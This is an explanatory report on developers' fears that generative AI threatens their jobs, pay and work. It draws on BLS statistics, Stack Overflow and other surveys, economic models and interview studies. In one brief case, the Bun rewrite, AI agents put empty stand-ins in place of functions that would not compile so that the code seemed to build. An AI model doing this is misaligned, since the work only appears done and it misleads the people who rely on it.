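# Generative AI and software developers' fear for their jobs: what it has to do with pay and treatment at work, and how far it is borne out

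## What does it mean to say that AI threatens developers' jobs?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code from instructions in ordinary language. Software developers, who design, build and maintain computer programs, are among its heaviest users, and many of them believe that it threatens their jobs. Some connect that belief with how their employers pay and treat them. A perceived threat is a developer's belief that AI could take their job or make it worse, whether or not jobs or wages then change.

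### What developers do

Writing code is only part of software developers' work and is "not their primary responsibility", according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* (last updated in August 2026). The profile also lists finding out what users need, designing a system to meet those needs, planning how its pieces will fit together, and later maintaining and documenting it. The United States had about 1.7 million such jobs in 2025, at a median wage of $135,980 a year.

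Surveys of working time support this, though they disagree on how much of the time goes to coding. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft developers in the United States and India how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the previous working week. Coding took about 11 per cent of the time, a little less than meetings and other communication. Debugging took about 9 per cent, designing systems 6 per cent, and reviewing colleagues' code 5 per cent. Only 484 of the 6,000 people invited replied, and a company-wide security drive at the time may have changed how they spent the week.

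The share of developers' time spent coding depends heavily on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which gathers several such surveys, puts it at 11 to 16 per cent under narrow definitions and above 60 per cent when coding includes debugging and tidying existing code. A tool that only sped up typing would therefore affect a small part of most developers' weeks, while one that also debugs, tests and reviews code would affect far more.

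### From finishing lines to finishing projects

In 2022 generative AI tools mostly helped developers type code. GitHub (2022), a company whose site developers use to store and share code, opened its Copilot assistant to everyone that June for $10 a month. According to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub's AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022), Copilot suggested the next line as the developer typed and could also suggest complete functions. The developer accepted or rejected each suggestion. By 2026 developers could give a whole task to an agent, a program that plans the steps, writes and runs the code, and corrects its own errors until the task is done.

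METR, a research organisation that tests AI, measures the change in a running set of results called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times human experts on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the humans needed. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR paper from 2025, reports a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model and finds that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of around 12 hours, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. An agent still fails half the time at that length, so somebody has to check the work.

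The best-documented large case is Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes moving 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days that May. Sumner spent about three hours settling with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how patterns in Zig should map to Rust, and tried the method on three files before starting on the other 1,445. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each copy that wrote code, two others only looked for faults in it. When copies began putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile, Sumner changed their instructions and left the repair to them. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices, and was estimated to be a year's work for three engineers. The rewrite broke 19 things that had worked before, and the team has since fixed them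 all.

The conditions were unusually good. Bun already had a test suite with a million checks, so the agents could detect mistakes at once. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, also had early access to the company's newest model. Even so, one engineer did the job, deciding what was worth doing, designing the process and judging the result.

### Four meanings of "threat"

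An employer can dismiss developers because AI now does enough of their work. It can also keep its current developers but stop hiring, which takes jobs from people who would have filled the next vacancies. *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted* (Rogelberg, 2025) gives the example of Klarna, a payments company that froze hiring after it began using an OpenAI chatbot. A spokesperson said AI let the company grow "without adding headcount as quickly". The chatbot answered customers and did no engineering, but a similar hiring freeze could happen in any occupation, and counts of dismissals would miss it.

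AI can threaten developers' pay without any change in headcount. A developer can keep the same job and do the same work but get a smaller pay rise, or a lower offer from the next employer, because employers now have another way to get some of the work done.

Finally, the job can get worse while the title and salary stay the same. In the Microsoft survey, developers wanted to spend about 20 per cent of an ideal week on coding, nearly twice what they actually spent, and less time on meetings, support tickets and security paperwork. If agents take over the coding and leave people the meetings and the checking, the week moves further from that ideal, though it moves closer if agents take the tickets and the paperwork.

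These outcomes can also move in opposite directions. A firm that hires fewer developers may pay more to the ones it keeps, so findings about pay are not enough to show what is happening to jobs.

### Insecurity and fairness

Job insecurity is worry about losing either the job itself or the parts of it that matter, such as pay, status or interesting work. A developer who watches an agent close a week's worth of bug reports may wonder whether the team will be cut in the next budget. An experienced developer may be sure of staying employed and still dread a future of checking code that an agent wrote. Job insecurity is broader than perceived threat, because it can come from a merger or a bad quarter as well as from AI.

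Organisational justice is how fair an employer seems to its employees. *It Is Giving Major Satisfaction* (Sesari, Sarro and Rastogi, 2025) applies the management scholar Jason Colquitt's framework, which divides organisational justice into four kinds, to software work.

| Kind | What it concerns | A developer's example |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Outcomes such as pay and recognition | Two developers build a feature together and only one gets a bonus |
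| Procedural | How the employer reaches its decisions | A manager rates developers by lines of code, whoever or whatever wrote them |
| Interpersonal | Respect and dignity in personal treatment | A manager jokes in a meeting that an agent could replace the team by Friday |
| Informational | Honest and clear explanation | A company cancels promotions and gives no reason |

A developer can judge the same employer well on one kind of fairness and badly on another, for instance by accepting a small rise but resenting that the company didn't explain how it set the amount. All four kinds are perceptions, so a salary can match the market rate and still seem unfair to the person who receives it.

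### Exposure, substitution and complementarity

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do, or how much of it people already use AI for. Researchers estimate the first by asking people, or a language model, to judge an occupation's tasks one by one, and the second by looking at real use. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, compared a leading measure of each type and found that they disagreed notably, but both ranked coding among the most exposed kinds of work. In Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude, computing and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of the queries, though they make up only 3.4 per cent of the American workforce. That high share is partly specific to Claude, as programming made up only 4.2 per cent of prompts in a similar study of ChatGPT.

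High exposure to AI does not show whether a job is in danger. AI substitutes for workers when it does their tasks in their place, and complements them when it makes their work more valuable. Crane and Soto regard coding assistants as complements, because a developer with an assistant gets more done in an hour. But if each developer produces more and customers want only a little more software, employers need fewer developers.

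The effect of AI on developers' jobs depends heavily on how much more software customers buy when its price falls. Suppose a tool doubles what a developer produces in an hour, wages stay the same, and the price of software falls by half. If customers buy twice as much, total hours of work do not change. If they buy only 1.4 times as much, hours fall by about 30 per cent, and if they buy four times as much, hours double. Hours change in proportion to *a*^(*ε*−1), where *a* is the gain in productivity and *ε*, the elasticity of demand, measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Employment falls when *ε* is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. Crane and Soto think a strong response is more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to invent uses for cheap code, and that only data can settle the size of the effect.

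Sumner's port can be read as agents replacing engineers or as agents doing work that would otherwise not have been done. The port would have taken three engineers a year, but Sumner writes that the team would never have spent that year on it and would realistically have gone on fixing the same bugs. On that account, no engineer lost work to the agents.

### Programmers and developers in US statistics

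American statisticians divide people who write software into two main occupations, computer programmers and software developers. Programmers turn developers' designs into instructions that a computer can follow, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*. Programmers held 121,200 jobs in 2024, and the Bureau expects that number to fall by 6 per cent by 2034. Software developers held about fourteen times as many jobs in 2025, and the Bureau expects that number to grow by 10 per cent by 2035.

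Headlines often confuse programmers with software developers. The 27.5 per cent fall in employment that Rogelberg reported in March 2025 was for programmers only, and VICE put the drop for software developers over the same period at 0.3 per cent.

Even so, the line between programmers and developers is hazy. The Bureau acknowledges that their duties overlap in some businesses, and *Computer Programmers*, a Labor Department task list on O*NET OnLine, includes "Java Developer" among its sample job titles. In household surveys, people give their job title and usual duties in their own words, and analysts then assign them an occupation. Crane and Soto read a published sample of these answers from 2018 and found that many people in the developer category had written things like "write code" or "coding". The Labor Department's task list for developers hardly mentions coding, and a model that scored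 occupations from their task lists rated the importance of programming at 2.28 out of 5 for developers and 4.75 for programmers. Crane and Soto judged the developers' score far too low, raised it to 4, and counted both occupations as coders.

Some of the fall in programmer jobs may therefore come from reclassifying workers. When a company gives a programmer a developer's title and duties, the number of programmers falls and the number of developers rises, but nobody loses their job. The Bureau expects some of the more skilled programming tasks to move to developers.

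### Why a belief and an outcome need different evidence

Surveys can show whether developers feel threatened, but the results depend on who replies and how the question is worded. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents choose to take part and that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the invitation. The question about AI use also changed in 2026, so that year's results are hard to compare with earlier ones. Even a larger or better sample would show only what developers believe, not whether their jobs are at risk.

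Developers know their own fears best, but their accounts are much weaker evidence about the labour market. Each developer sees only one or a few employers, and a survey of people in work misses those whom nobody hired. Measuring changes in jobs and pay requires payroll records, household surveys and wage data. These records can show that hiring fell, but not why. Crane and Soto had to separate the slowdown in coders' jobs from the slowdown in the industries that employ them before they could connect any of it with AI, and even then they could not rule out that tasks had moved to other occupations.

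Developers' belief that AI threatens their jobs would be worth measuring even if the records showed no job losses, because a developer who wrongly feels replaceable may still decide not to ask for a rise.

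## How many developers feel threatened by AI?

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about one in seven respondents said AI threatened their job. In 2026, about a quarter of the developers in another survey expected to have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. Also in 2026, web developers in a third survey ranked job loss as the top risk of AI. Among tech workers of all kinds, 22 per cent worried that AI would cost them their job, and 41 per cent were at least moderately worried about a layoff.

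The figures differ mainly because the questions differ. A developer can fear a layoff without blaming AI, or expect to keep their current job but doubt there will be another. Most respondents volunteered, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for developers as a whole.

### "A threat to your current job"

Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) asked the most direct question: "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?" 15.0 per cent said yes, 21.3 per cent were unsure and 63.6 per cent said no. The survey had more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries. About a fifth came from the United States, followed by Germany with 8.6 per cent and India with 7.2 per cent.

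Because the question is limited to a developer's "current" job, someone who expects to keep that job but doubts that anyone will offer them another can truthfully answer no. So can someone who takes "threat" to mean dismissal and expects to spend years checking an agent's code on a flat salary. About one respondent in nine was a student, and many students have no developer job to lose.

Fifteen per cent of respondents said AI was a threat to their jobs, but more than a third said either that it was or that they were unsure.

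Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) compares developers' answers from 2024 and 2025. The share who were concerned stayed at 15.0 per cent, but on this comparison developers grew more confident, as the unsure fell from 27.1 to 21.3 per cent and the unconcerned rose from 57.9 to 63.6 per cent.

The comparison between 57.9 and 63.6 per cent is probably faulty. Both figures appear in a passage about people learning to code, but secondary reports of the 2025 results compare the same 63.6 per cent with 68 per cent the year before. The simplest explanation is that 57.9 per cent describes learners in 2024 and 63.6 per cent describes all respondents in 2025. If so, the share of all respondents who saw no threat fell by more than four points, rather than rising by nearly six.

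### Changing careers and ranking risks

*State of Devs 2026* (2026), a survey by Devographics, has answers from 5,463 developers, collected between July and September 2026. Devographics asked them how likely they were to have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. Of the 5,334 who answered this question, 8 per cent thought it very likely, 18 per cent somewhat likely and 24 per cent as likely as not. Half thought it unlikely.

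The question does not mention AI. Respondents may have had ill health or a shrinking industry in mind, and nearly one in ten had lost a job in a layoff during the previous nine months. Miranda Heath, who wrote the survey's overview, thinks AI is adding to the uncertainty, but these answers don't measure by how much. The question also sets a high threshold, because a developer who loses one job to an AI agent and then finds another development job has not changed careers.

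The 2026 edition of Sacha Greif's State of Web Dev AI survey had answers from 7,258 developers, according to beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*. It asked developers to respond to the statement "AI tools are a threat to my job security" and to pick the general AI risks that concerned them most. *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026) reports that job loss came first among those risks.

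Most of these developers rely on the tools they worry about. CyberMaterial's *Web devs fear AI job displacement*, a summary of the results, reports that 74 per cent call AI tools integral to their workflow and 64 per cent feel more productive. Greif also repeats a commenter's point that a boss who believes AI can do a developer's job may fire the developer even if it can't. On that view, developers who know the tools' faults well could still have good reason to be afraid.

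But the ranking doesn't show how many developers feel threatened, because an item can lead a long list with well under half the votes. The list also covered AI risks in general, so a developer who feels safe could choose job loss out of concern for other people.

### More work for the same pay

*How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) reports a survey of tech workers of all kinds, including designers, researchers, data analysts and founders. Noam Segal is a researcher, and Lenny Rachitsky writes a newsletter about building products and managing careers. Every respondent they quote with a job title works in product management, so product managers may be heavily represented. The results are better evidence about the industry that employs many developers than about developers themselves.

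Only 22 per cent worried about losing their job to AI, making it one of the least common worries. By comparison, 51 per cent worried that their employer would expect more work for the same pay, 46 per cent feared getting stuck at an unsustainable pace, and 41 per cent feared that the quality of their work would fall. People could choose more than one worry.

Developers can feel threatened by extra work for the same pay as well as by replacement. Between 51 and 73 per cent of respondents must have worried about at least one of these, depending on how many worried about both. That is more than twice the share who feared replacement.

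Segal and Rachitsky also asked, "How worried are you about being laid off in the next year?" About 41 per cent were at least moderately worried. Half of respondents said AI was replacing parts of their job to at least a moderate extent, but they were hardly more worried about layoffs than the rest. The correlation between the two answers was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Segal and Rachitsky conclude that people fear layoffs but mostly do not blame AI.

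The correlation supports a narrower conclusion, because opposite effects would cancel out in an average. Developers whose dullest tasks have gone to AI may feel safer, while those who have lost the core of the job may feel less safe. Developers can also fear that AI will take a job it has not yet touched, for instance because the chief executive keeps talking about it.

The gap between the 41 per cent who were worried about a layoff and the 22 per cent who feared losing their job to AI doesn't show much about whether worried developers blame AI. The 41 per cent includes people who were moderately worried, while the 22 per cent ticked an item on a list. Only 19.9 per cent were "very" or "extremely" worried about a layoff, which is close to the share who feared losing their job to AI, but the percentages don't show whether these were the same people.

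### How the wording moves the percentage

The table shortens some of the questions. Developers answered the first three, though Stack Overflow's respondents included students. Tech workers of all kinds answered the rest.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | Is AI a threat to your current job? | 15.0% yes, 21.3% unsure |
| Devographics, 2026 | Will you have to change careers within five years, for reasons beyond your control? | 26% somewhat or very likely |
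| Greif, 2026 | Which general AI risks concern you most? | Job loss came first |
| Segal and Rachitsky, 2026 | What worries you about AI's effect on your career? | 22% losing the job to AI, 51% more work for the same pay |
| Segal and Rachitsky, 2026 | How worried are you about a layoff in the next year? | 41.2% at least moderately |
| Segal and Rachitsky, 2026 | Is AI replacing parts of your job? | Half, to at least a moderate extent |

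Job loss ranked first in Greif's survey and near the bottom in Segal and Rachitsky's, and much of the difference is probably due to the other concerns each survey listed. Greif's developers weighed job loss against matters such as military use of AI, environmental damage and security flaws, few of which would affect a web developer's daily work. Segal and Rachitsky's respondents weighed it against overwork and declining quality, which many of them were already experiencing.

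*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey report by JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, fits this reading. Developers' fears centre on losing control, the quality and security of code, and their own sense of competence, so their job insecurity is more about the work itself than about dismissal.

The cut-off between worried and not worried can change a result as much as the wording of the question does. In Segal and Rachitsky's layoff question, 20 per cent were worried if only the "very" and "extremely" worried count, 41 per cent if the moderately worried count too, and 72 per cent if everyone with any worry counts. Devographics' result also depends on the cut-off, as 8 per cent thought a forced change of career very likely, 26 per cent at least somewhat likely, and 50 per cent at least as likely as not.

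New answer options can change a survey's results even when opinions stay the same. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked developers whether they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, somewhat or highly, and about a third chose one of the two trusting answers. In 2026 the options came with conditions, such as trusting AI "when I can easily verify the output", and 87 per cent expressed some level of trust. Stack Overflow (2026) called this a huge increase. Some of the increase may be real, but a developer who checks everything could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and the verification answer in 2026 without any change of mind. Results from a question about threat could shift in the same way if it offered the answer "yes, but not in the next few years".

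People also seem less worried when asked about their own jobs than when asked about their field. When Segal and Rachitsky asked how likely people were to recommend a career in their role to a friend starting out, 53 per cent would have advised against it. So would a third of those who were optimistic about their own careers. One respondent felt lucky to be late in a career and expected to be safe, but doubted they would be able to hire or mentor newcomers. That person could answer no to Stack Overflow's question and still believe that AI is closing the profession to others.

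### Who answers

Stack Overflow reaches survey respondents through its site, which draws frequent visitors, and through its blog and email list. It also relies on respondents to pass the link on, and in *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026) it encouraged them to share it "far and wide".

AI may be changing who hears of Stack Overflow's survey. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64 per cent of respondents say they visit the site less for simple questions, now that chatbots and AI summaries answer them. Developers who have stopped visiting are less likely to see the invitation to take part. They may be the most enthusiastic users of AI, but it is hard to say whether that makes them more or less afraid for their jobs.

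The organisers of the State of Web Dev AI survey warn, in a passage that beSpacific quotes, that developers who already use AI and care about it are probably more likely to fill it in.

A bigger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias. Suppose 30 per cent of developers are enthusiasts, and 10 per cent of enthusiasts feel threatened, compared with 25 per cent of other developers. The true share is then 20.5 per cent. If enthusiasts are three times as likely to answer, they make up 56 per cent of the respondents, and the survey gives 16.6 per cent.

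JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), which covers 24,534 developers, corrects for some of the imbalance by counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. It weights answers by geography, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products, and acknowledges that some bias may remain. Weighting can give Indian developers their proper share of the total, but it would not correct the results if frightened developers there were more likely to answer than confident ones.

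People also drop out partway through surveys. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey had 103 questions, up from 62 the year before. It received 30,903 responses, but only 14,428 people, fewer than half, answered the question about their attitude to AI. By contrast, 98 per cent of Devographics' respondents answered its question about changing careers. People who leave questions unanswered in a long survey may be busy, or tired of being asked about AI, and those two groups may feel differently about their jobs.

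### From 2023 to 2026

Use of AI tools grew much faster than any measured fear of them. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who used AI tools in their development work rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 62 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025.

The share of developers with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 72.0 to 59.7 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 6.4 to 20.4 per cent. Even so, only 15 per cent of respondents in 2025 thought AI threatened their job. Dislike of the tools may have limited this fear. In 2025, 66 per cent of respondents complained of AI answers that were almost right but not quite, and more distrusted the tools' accuracy than trusted it. Developers who have to fix such answers have some reason to feel needed.

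That reassurance may not have lasted. In the 2025 survey, 31 per cent of respondents used AI agents, and in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026, 59 per cent did. In the State of Web Dev AI survey, the share of code that developers produced with AI rose from 28 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026. The 15 per cent figure comes from a time when most respondents did not yet use agents.

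Stack Overflow changed its survey question about AI use in 2026. Our World in Data notes that the survey also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so analysts now have to pick out people who create code as a primary part of their job. The share working in an organisation of one also rose from 3.9 to 10.5 per cent. These people have no employer who could replace them with AI, though their customers might.

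Related measures got worse in 2026. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who were unhappy at work rose from 28.4 to 32.6 per cent, and among Segal and Rachitsky's tech workers, optimism about their own careers fell from 54.8 to 48.7 per cent. Growing fear of AI could explain both changes, but so could a poor job market or a heavier workload. Segal and Rachitsky found that worry about layoffs was more closely linked to pessimism than anything else they measured, with a correlation of −0.47. They first asked about layoffs in 2026, so they cannot show whether the worry had grown.

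### Experience, role and company size

Segal and Rachitsky give the most detailed comparisons by role, but their figures cover tech workers, not only developers. People in data and analytics were the most likely to fear losing their job to AI, at 38 per cent, followed by researchers at 36 per cent. Only 15 per cent of founders, who had the least to fear from an employer, were anxious about job security, compared with 51 per cent of researchers. Designers stood out on pay, with 61 per cent worried about doing more work for the same money.

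Among staff without management duties, those early in their careers were the most likely to feel that AI had unsettled their place at work, at 27 per cent, but they were also among the more optimistic. They may feel unsettled and still expect to adapt. Senior staff without management duties were the least willing to recommend their field. They scored −49 on the scale Segal and Rachitsky use, compared with −23 for vice-presidents and −5 for founders. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and the score is usually calculated by subtracting the share of lukewarm and negative answers from the share of enthusiastic ones. Some senior staff may feel secure in their own jobs but think that newcomers can no longer get into the field.

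Learners in Stack Overflow's survey look less certain than other respondents, if the 2024 figures do describe learners. More than a quarter of them could not say whether AI threatened their job, and the share who said it did not was ten percentage points lower than among all respondents. Some of that uncertainty is unsurprising, since learners have not yet started the job.

Worry also grows with company size. At firms with more than 10,000 employees, 23 per cent of respondents felt destabilised by AI, against 15 per cent at firms with up to ten, and staff at the largest firms worried most about layoffs. Contractors and freelancers were among the least burned out but worried more about layoffs than any other employment group. This is probably because a client can drop them more easily than an employer can dismiss staff, so their fear may have little to do with AI.

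How working with AI had changed people's view of themselves as professionals explained more about their optimism than their role, level and company size did together. About 49 per cent felt able to do more and better work, 14 per cent were less sure where they stood, and 5 per cent felt less essential or less valuable. Those who felt diminished were far gloomier about their careers than those who felt more capable. But people answered both questions in the same sitting, and someone having a bad month at work could well give a gloomy answer to each.

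## Why do some developers feel replaceable and others more capable?

Developers tend to feel replaceable when AI takes over the work that showed them they were good at their job, and more capable when it takes over work that slowed them down. This is the best explanation from studies using interviews and open-ended survey answers for the split in Segal and Rachitsky's survey, where about half of tech workers felt able to do more and better work. Those studies mostly used small groups of volunteers, so they show how these feelings arise much better than how common they are. Some people feel both ways about the same tool.

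### What 121 professionals wrote

In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues study technostress, the strain of using technology and adapting to it. They asked 121 software professionals in 26 countries whether and how the growth of AI had made them worried or uncertain about their future careers. Two researchers coded the answers separately, settled their differences and grouped the codes into six themes of concern and a seventh for people who saw AI as an opportunity. One answer could count towards several themes.

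| What people described | People (of 121) |
|---|---|
| Doubt that software development will remain a viable career | 55 |
| Changes in what developers do and are responsible for | 36 |
| Pressure to keep adapting or change direction | 31 |
| New pressures and expectations from employers | 25 |
| Doubt about the value of their expertise | 24 |
| Obstacles to entering the profession or moving up | 21 |
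| AI as an opportunity and not a threat | 29 |

The 55 people who doubted the career's future wrote about layoffs, falling demand and difficulty finding another job. Many others worried about how the job would change. One developer feared moving from "actual coding and problem solving to just reviewing AI code all day".

Those 55 people make up 45 per cent of the sample, three times the share of Stack Overflow's 2025 respondents who called AI a threat to their current job. But de Souza Santos and colleagues asked about concerns over a whole future career, so even a mild worry about the distant future counts. Also, 75 of their 121 respondents had five years' experience or less. Most of the 121 came through Prolific, a service that recruits people for studies, and 16 worked for one South American company. The researchers call the results preliminary and do not claim that they represent the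 profession.

When asked separately about times AI had made work harder or more stressful, only 13 people reported none. So at least 16 of the 29 who saw AI as an opportunity seem to have had trouble with it at work.

### Experienced staff at a Danish company

*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) draws on interviews with people much further into their careers. Of the 21 interviewees, 19 had spent at least ten years in the industry. All worked for a Danish company with about 1,200 employees that makes software for health services, government and tax authorities. The company had introduced generative AI about a year earlier and encouraged staff to use it without requiring them to.

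The interviews lasted 50 minutes on average and covered how people used AI, how they felt about the change and why they were concerned. Twelve participants later read a report of the findings and generally recognised their own experience in it.

Alami and colleagues identified five psychological costs. Uncertainty distress is the strain of not knowing which skills and ways of working will last. Accountability anxiety comes from answering for work that one does not fully understand. It adds to a third cost, mental load, because people check the AI's output line by line. Some people's craft identity suffers, and they no longer recognise their professional selves in what they do. Some find less meaning and satisfaction in the work. The table shows how many people in each role described each cost.

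| Cost | Software engineers (10) | Architects (3) | Testers (3) | Senior managers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty distress | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Accountability anxiety | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heavier mental load | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disrupted craft identity | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Less meaning and satisfaction | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Alami and colleagues think the drawbacks depend on agency displacement, which is how far AI takes over the work in which people use their judgement and expertise. Engineers show their expertise by writing code, and AI now writes much of it. Architects decide how the parts of a system fit together and testers judge whether the system works, and AI mostly helped them do this.

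The explanation fits the interviews, but it was drawn from them, so they can't be used to test it. The counts are also rough. A person who mentioned a drawback once counts the same as one who kept returning to it, and the researchers discuss a test manager's fears under craft identity but count no testers there. The company's AI programme director recruited the volunteers, knew who they were and gave one of the interviews, so some people may have held back.

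The test manager also feared for her job, saying that "a tester is easier to fire than an architect". She chose not to try more advanced AI tools at work because she thought a mistake would have worse consequences for someone in her role.

### Similar worries in 2023

Engineers had some of these worries when AI could do much less. In mid-2023, for *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain*, Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2024) surveyed 35 engineers at a mid-sized American software company and interviewed 11. They were studying occupational identity, the sense of who they are that people get from their work. They asked how AI affected three needs that psychologists link to motivation: feeling competent, in control of one's actions and connected to colleagues.

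Engineers described threats to all three, but they often saw other people's jobs as the ones in danger. Juniors worried about future entry-level staff, and seniors pointed to juniors and customer support. One junior had heard of people asking ChatGPT to write scripts, "which is, in fact, my entire job", but could not imagine trusting the result. Schmitt and colleagues interpret this tendency as a way for engineers to protect their identity. It may also help explain why surveys find people less worried about their own jobs than about their field.

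### How AI makes developers feel replaceable

For many developers, writing code was both the work and the proof that they could do it. When AI writes the code and the developer reads and approves it, the developer gets less of that proof. One engineer told Alami and colleagues about working hard to learn keyboard shortcuts and move quickly around a large codebase, and being proud of those skills, which no longer seemed important. Another said the final product "feels like something I didn't make anymore".

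In the technostress study, 22 people described having less ownership of their technical work, or less control over it, while still being responsible for it. People usually understand code less well if they did not write it, so checking it takes more effort and leaves them less confident. A developer can work harder than before and still feel that the AI did the real work.

In *Out of Place in My Own Work*, Russo (2026) describes a similar unease about craft and identity, based on interviews with 21 engineers in different roles and organisations. Russo also found changes in how team members recognise each other's work. That could deepen the problem, since developers also learn that they are good at something from colleagues' praise.

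Developers are also unsure which of their skills will stay valuable. They have always had to learn new tools, but a programming language usually changes slowly enough to master. The people Alami and colleagues interviewed felt AI changed before they could settle into a way of working with it. One spent free time trying to keep up, and another thought the lessons from the company's AI experiments soon went out of date. Developers who can't tell which skills employers will want next year may struggle to explain, even to themselves, why an employer should keep them.

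Others fear that AI is taking away the entry-level work with which developers start their careers. Developers have traditionally learned by doing routine tasks, such as fixing simple bugs. If AI does those tasks, a company has less reason to hire juniors, and those it does hire get less of the practice they need to become seniors. The fear is common, whether or not companies have hired fewer juniors. Adaptavist, a software firm, surveyed 1,000 developers in five countries, and three in ten said AI was already harming their career progression (Woollacott, 2026, *'Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology'*). Their complaints included a lack of opportunities to learn by doing.

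Developers can fear for newcomers and still think coding is worth learning. Salivio (2026) reports in *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* that 82 per cent of IT professionals surveyed by DevITJobs, a European job board, said learning to code was worthwhile. A job board has an interest in that answer, but it fits the interviews, in which people rarely said that expertise had become useless and worried instead about how anyone would acquire it.

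Finally, developers compare themselves with a tool they have watched do their own task. This comparison may look worse to those who have not used the tool. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked programmers to rate 26 activities and experiences on a five-point scale, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. The 48 who had used AI reported almost no change in how much they found and fixed bugs themselves, while nine who had never programmed with AI expected a fall of 1.78 points. The second group is very small, and some of its members may avoid AI because they already dislike it.

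### AI skill threat

Cat Hicks and colleagues described part of this fear before coding agents became common. *The New Developer*, their study of more than 3,000 engineers and developers, defined AI skill threat as developers' worry that their current skills will quickly become obsolete as coding with AI spreads. In slides from June 2024 on the same research, Hicks (2024) lists the fears involved: that others won't see them fairly, that they won't change their skills fast enough, and that they will lose what they love in the work. Hicks also reports that 43 per cent of developers experienced AI skill threat.

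Developers who believed strongly in competition and "innate brilliance" were more likely to report AI skill threat, while those who felt they belonged and whose teams had a learning culture were less likely to. *The New Developer* explains this difference without assuming that AI works better in some teams than in others. If developers think talent is fixed and colleagues are rivals, a tool that makes everyone quicker takes away their advantage, whereas developers whose teams treat not knowing something as normal can see the tool as one more thing to learn.

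These are correlations, so the cause could run the other way. A developer who is already afraid of falling behind may see colleagues as rivals or feel less at home in the team. The study's publisher, Pluralsight, also has a stake in the result, because *The New Developer Research Paper* recommends investing in learning and Pluralsight sells technical training.

AI skill threat was higher among developers from racial minorities. According to Pluralsight, 56 per cent of them also had a negative view of the quality of AI's work, compared with 28 per cent of all developers. They therefore did not feel more threatened simply because the tools impressed them more. They may have doubted that others would judge them fairly once AI was involved, one of the fears Hicks lists.

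### Who feels more capable

Of the 29 people in the technostress study who saw AI as an opportunity, some thought it could not replace important parts of software development, and others thought it would bring them new kinds of work. Architects were among the most enthusiastic users at the Danish company. One with 30 years in the industry could now build prototypes without waiting for a programmer, and told Alami and colleagues it was like having "a developer in my back pocket". A test engineer enjoyed using AI to find gaps in her tests. AI gave them both something they had lacked and left them the part of the job they cared about.

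In 2023 a senior engineer told Schmitt and colleagues that work that used to take a week to get running now took three or four days, including the time spent sifting out ChatGPT's bad answers.

In a survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues, summarised by Mali and colleagues, 481 programmers most wanted to hand over to AI the tasks they enjoyed least, such as writing tests. They were least willing to hand over building new features, which they enjoyed most. Developers who can choose what to delegate will probably feel helped more often than those who cannot. Some of the Danish engineers used this freedom to protect their skills, and one began each day by writing code by hand. That habit would be harder to keep where an employer insists on AI.

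Developers can also feel capable by changing what they take pride in. GitHub's *The new identity of a developer* reports that the developers who had gone furthest with AI saw themselves less as producers of code and more as its "creative director". They thought their main skills were directing AI and checking its work. However, GitHub sells Copilot, and developers who disliked this way of working are unlikely to have gone so far with it. People at the Danish company also began to take pride in delivering software rather than writing code, but Alami and colleagues regard that as a way of coping with a loss. Developers who describe this change in similar words may therefore be newly confident or resigned.

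One person can also feel both ways. The architect who described AI as a developer in his back pocket also complained that it was "taking away all the fun parts" and had made him a "prompt monkey". Another engineer dreaded building a mobile feature he did not understand until he could ask Claude to analyse the problem, but he then worried about whether he could vouch for the result.

### Does seniority protect developers?

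Experienced developers might seem safer because they understand whole systems and can spot AI's mistakes, and the 2023 interviews support this. Schmitt and colleagues compared six juniors, with less than five years' experience, and five seniors, with more. The juniors liked AI's speed but feared that relying on it would stop them learning, so some limited their use of it. The seniors did not feel that AI threatened their competence. They worried about juniors adding code they did not understand, which made senior engineers more necessary.

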